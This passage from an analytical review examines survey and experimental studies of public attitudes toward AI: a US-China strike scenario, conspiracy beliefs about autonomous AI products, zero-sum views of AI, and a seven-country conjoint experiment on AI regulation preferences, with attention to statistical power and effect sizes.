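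Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in their support for cooperation, but with about 20 of each, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Equal support would also be consistent with their different decisions about the strike, because the scenario rules out cooperation before participants decide. Someone who would have much preferred a treaty may still order an attack once it seems too late for one.

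The scenario also combines the fear that people will lose control of AI with the fear that a country will use AI to control others. One participant may order the strike because China is about to gain overwhelming military power, and another because nobody will be able to stop a self-improving system that commands an army. Researchers could separate these motives by telling some participants that Chinese engineers can switch the system off at any time. That would remove much of the reason to strike for participants who fear a runaway system, but not for those who fear Chinese power.

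In the experiment that used the version described above, 42 people from a chat group associated with LessWrong estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China within the next 100 years. About half of them first decided whether to authorise the strike, and 38% of that half (about eight people) authorised it.

| Event within 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
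|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a test that combined them gave a p-value of 0.040. But with 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.86 standard deviations on a single question. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that would be about 22 points, far more than the five to nine points observed. Combining the four questions helps, but not as much as asking four separate groups would, because people who expect inspections probably also expect a pause. If the combined test did not account for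 this correlation, its p-value is too low.

This result is consistent with the lack of change in the other experiment, because expecting cooperation is different from supporting it. People may have concluded that a near-disaster would frighten governments into an agreement, without wanting an agreement any more than before. Expectations could still affect how fast people want AI to develop, since slowing down is more attractive when the other side is likely to slow down too. But even after reading the scenario, participants thought a mutual pause within a century was unlikely.

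### AI that acts on its own

The dual-process model predicts that people high in SDO will fear AI only if they see it as a rival. That view should be more common when AI seems to act independently. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing an AI as independent makes people more suspicious, though they did not measure SDO.

In an initial survey, 300 Americans answered questions about two kinds of conspiracy belief: that governments and companies secretly use AI to control people, and that AI itself intends to control humanity. People who thought AI could operate without human help were more likely to hold such beliefs (a correlation of 0.32). People who thought the interests of AI and humans were aligned were less likely to hold them (−0.19). These beliefs were not significantly related to how intelligent people considered AI.

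Belief in hidden control of AI and belief in hidden control through AI correlated so strongly, at 0.78, that the researchers treated them as one. People who suspect one usually suspect the other, even though the two may call for opposite policies. Some of this correlation may come from a tendency to agree with any gloomy statement about AI.

In three experiments, Zhao and colleagues then varied how they described an invented AI product, either ShopWise, which recommends purchases in a shopping app, or ChatBanker, which answers questions in a banking app. The descriptions differed in whether the AI needed instructions or information from its users and whether it aimed to serve the users' interests or those of the company behind it. The table shows effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

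| Experiment | Measure | Effect of an AI that needs no user input | Effect of an AI that serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | Conspiracy belief | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| | Perceived threat to society | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | Conspiracy belief | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Perceived threat to society | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | Conspiracy belief | 0.43 | 0.47 |
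| | Perceived threat to society | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Each comparison in the experiments with 400 people is between two groups of about 200, enough to reliably detect differences of 0.28 or more. The combined American and Chinese sample is large enough to detect differences of 0.20 or more. All six effects on conspiracy belief are larger than these limits, and similar results in three experiments are much less likely to be due to chance than a single result. The effects on perceived threat are less consistent. The ChatBanker texts may have been weaker, since they changed how independent the AI seemed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.4 points in the first ShopWise experiment.

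Even the more suspicious groups did not, on average, believe in a conspiracy. In the first ShopWise experiment, the description of an independent AI made people less sure that nothing sinister was going on, raising the average from 2.83 to 3.74, still below the scale's midpoint of 4.

People may have been alarmed more by surveillance by a company, which is control through AI, than by the AI's independence. A banking assistant that gives personalised answers without asking for any information must already have collected data about its users, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions of autonomy raised the possibility of privacy invasion. A fairer test would describe two systems that hold the same data, only one of which waits for permission before it acts.

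It also seems harsh to call all of this suspicion conspiracy thinking. Some participants read that an AI served the company at the centre of the scenario, which gave them a reason to think the company might use it against them.

Americans held stronger conspiracy beliefs than Chinese participants. The researchers had predicted that the AI's independence would alarm Americans more, but found no significant difference. Whose interests the AI served had a much larger effect in China (about 0.8 standard deviations) than in the United States (about 0.2). But Chinese participants also noticed this part of the description more, so they may have reacted more strongly partly because they found the text more convincing.

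None of these experiments asked about regulation or pace. Someone who distrusts a shopping app may simply delete it.

People who see AI as a competitor may also believe that any gain for machines is a loss for humans. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference abstract, summarises ten studies of this zero-sum belief. It reports that the belief makes people averse to AI because AI seems to threaten human identity. The effect is stronger when AI is superior or does tasks that humans also do, and weaker when the task is dangerous. For example, a person might resent an AI that writes poetry but welcome one that defuses bombs. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so these ten studies are weaker evidence than ten fully reported ones would be.

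One defensive response Wang describes is denying that AI is competent. If that is right, zero-sum beliefs could make people dislike AI while lowering their estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, because they would think AI isn't competent enough to take over. A survey that measured only perceived risk could then miss this hostility, and people might want AI slowed for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

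### Choosing between policies

In the experiments described so far, participants usually judged one statement or product at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between policies. They ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people compare policy packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much weight each feature carries. One pair looked like this:

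| Feature | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Someone may pick Policy 1 because it aims at safety, because they trust governments more than companies, or because they want national rules, and researchers can't tell which from one choice. But each participant saw nine pairs of policies, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the features varied from pair to pair. Across all 256,302 policies shown, safety appeared about equally often with governments and with firms, and with national and with international rules. The effects of these other features therefore average out when the researchers compare how often people chose policies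 aimed at safety with how often they chose policies aimed at innovation.

A policy's chance of being chosen was 12.5 percentage points higher if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. It was 2.9 points higher if government authorities rather than technology firms developed the policy, and also 2.9 points higher if the rules were international rather than national. A national policy for innovation, developed by a government, had a 43.7% chance of being chosen over a random alternative. Policy 1 differs from it only in aiming at safety, so its chance is 43.7 + 12.5, or about 56%. Policy 2 also aims at innovation, but technology firms develop it and its rules are international. Its chance is 43.7 − 2.9 + 2.9, or about 44%, because the preference for international rules offsets the preference for government over firms.

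The results differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added, with "n.s." meaning not significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
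| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |

Only the two countries at the centre of the supposed race showed no preference for international rules. The American null result is informative, unlike those from groups of 20, because the experiment could reliably detect a preference of about 1.9 points among Americans. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 1.7, so Americans on average have at most a slight preference for international rules.

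This is hard to reconcile with the strong support for a joint project in the two small experiments, unless the questions measured different things. People who prefer cooperation to a "competitive race" may have no view on whether rules for workplace AI should be national or international. They might also want shared control of superintelligence but not of ordinary AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their country's competitive position. That is plausible, since a country that is ahead has more to lose from shared rules. But the comparison includes only two leading powers, so other explanations also fit. For instance, both countries are very large, and their citizens may prefer national rules on many subjects.

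The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. One country's restraint in war achieves little if its opponents show none, which gives people a reason to want common rules. Before the questions about warfare, participants also read that some people worry about arms races. Because everyone read this, the experiment cannot show whether it affected their answers.

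International rules had essentially no advantage among nationalists, defined as people who did not want their country to give up sovereignty to solve global problems. This is not very surprising, because the question used to identify nationalists is so similar to the choice it predicts. A measure of social dominance orientation (SDO), or of the belief that one country's gain is another's loss, would have been a better test of the theories about dominance.

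Left-right ideology mattered little for any of the three features. The researchers measured it with questions about income equality, public ownership and who should provide for people, so it may not capture attitudes toward foreign rivals. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership in AI important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Party may therefore matter for whether people want to win an AI race, even if their economic views have little to do with which rules they prefer.

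Perceived risk was more strongly associated with people's preferences. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, had a stronger preference for safety. Participants with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than those with none of these. These associations do not establish causes.

The preference for safety is also more robust than the other two, as it did not depend significantly on whether a topic came first, second or third. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for the last topic than for the first, a change nearly as large as the preference itself. The preference for governments over firms also grew and, judging by the published figures, was only about half a point for the first topic. People may have been forming their opinions as they answered.

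Inattention probably does not explain these results. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

People can choose safety over innovation without wanting AI to slow down, since a rule could require better testing without delaying anything. The policies also didn't mention a rival that might pull ahead. For American participants, researchers could add a fourth feature, whether China adopts the same rules. If Americans chose safety much less often when China did not adopt them, rivalry would be weakening their support for caution. If their choices stayed the same, the argument that rules are acceptable only when China follows them would have little influence on public opinion.
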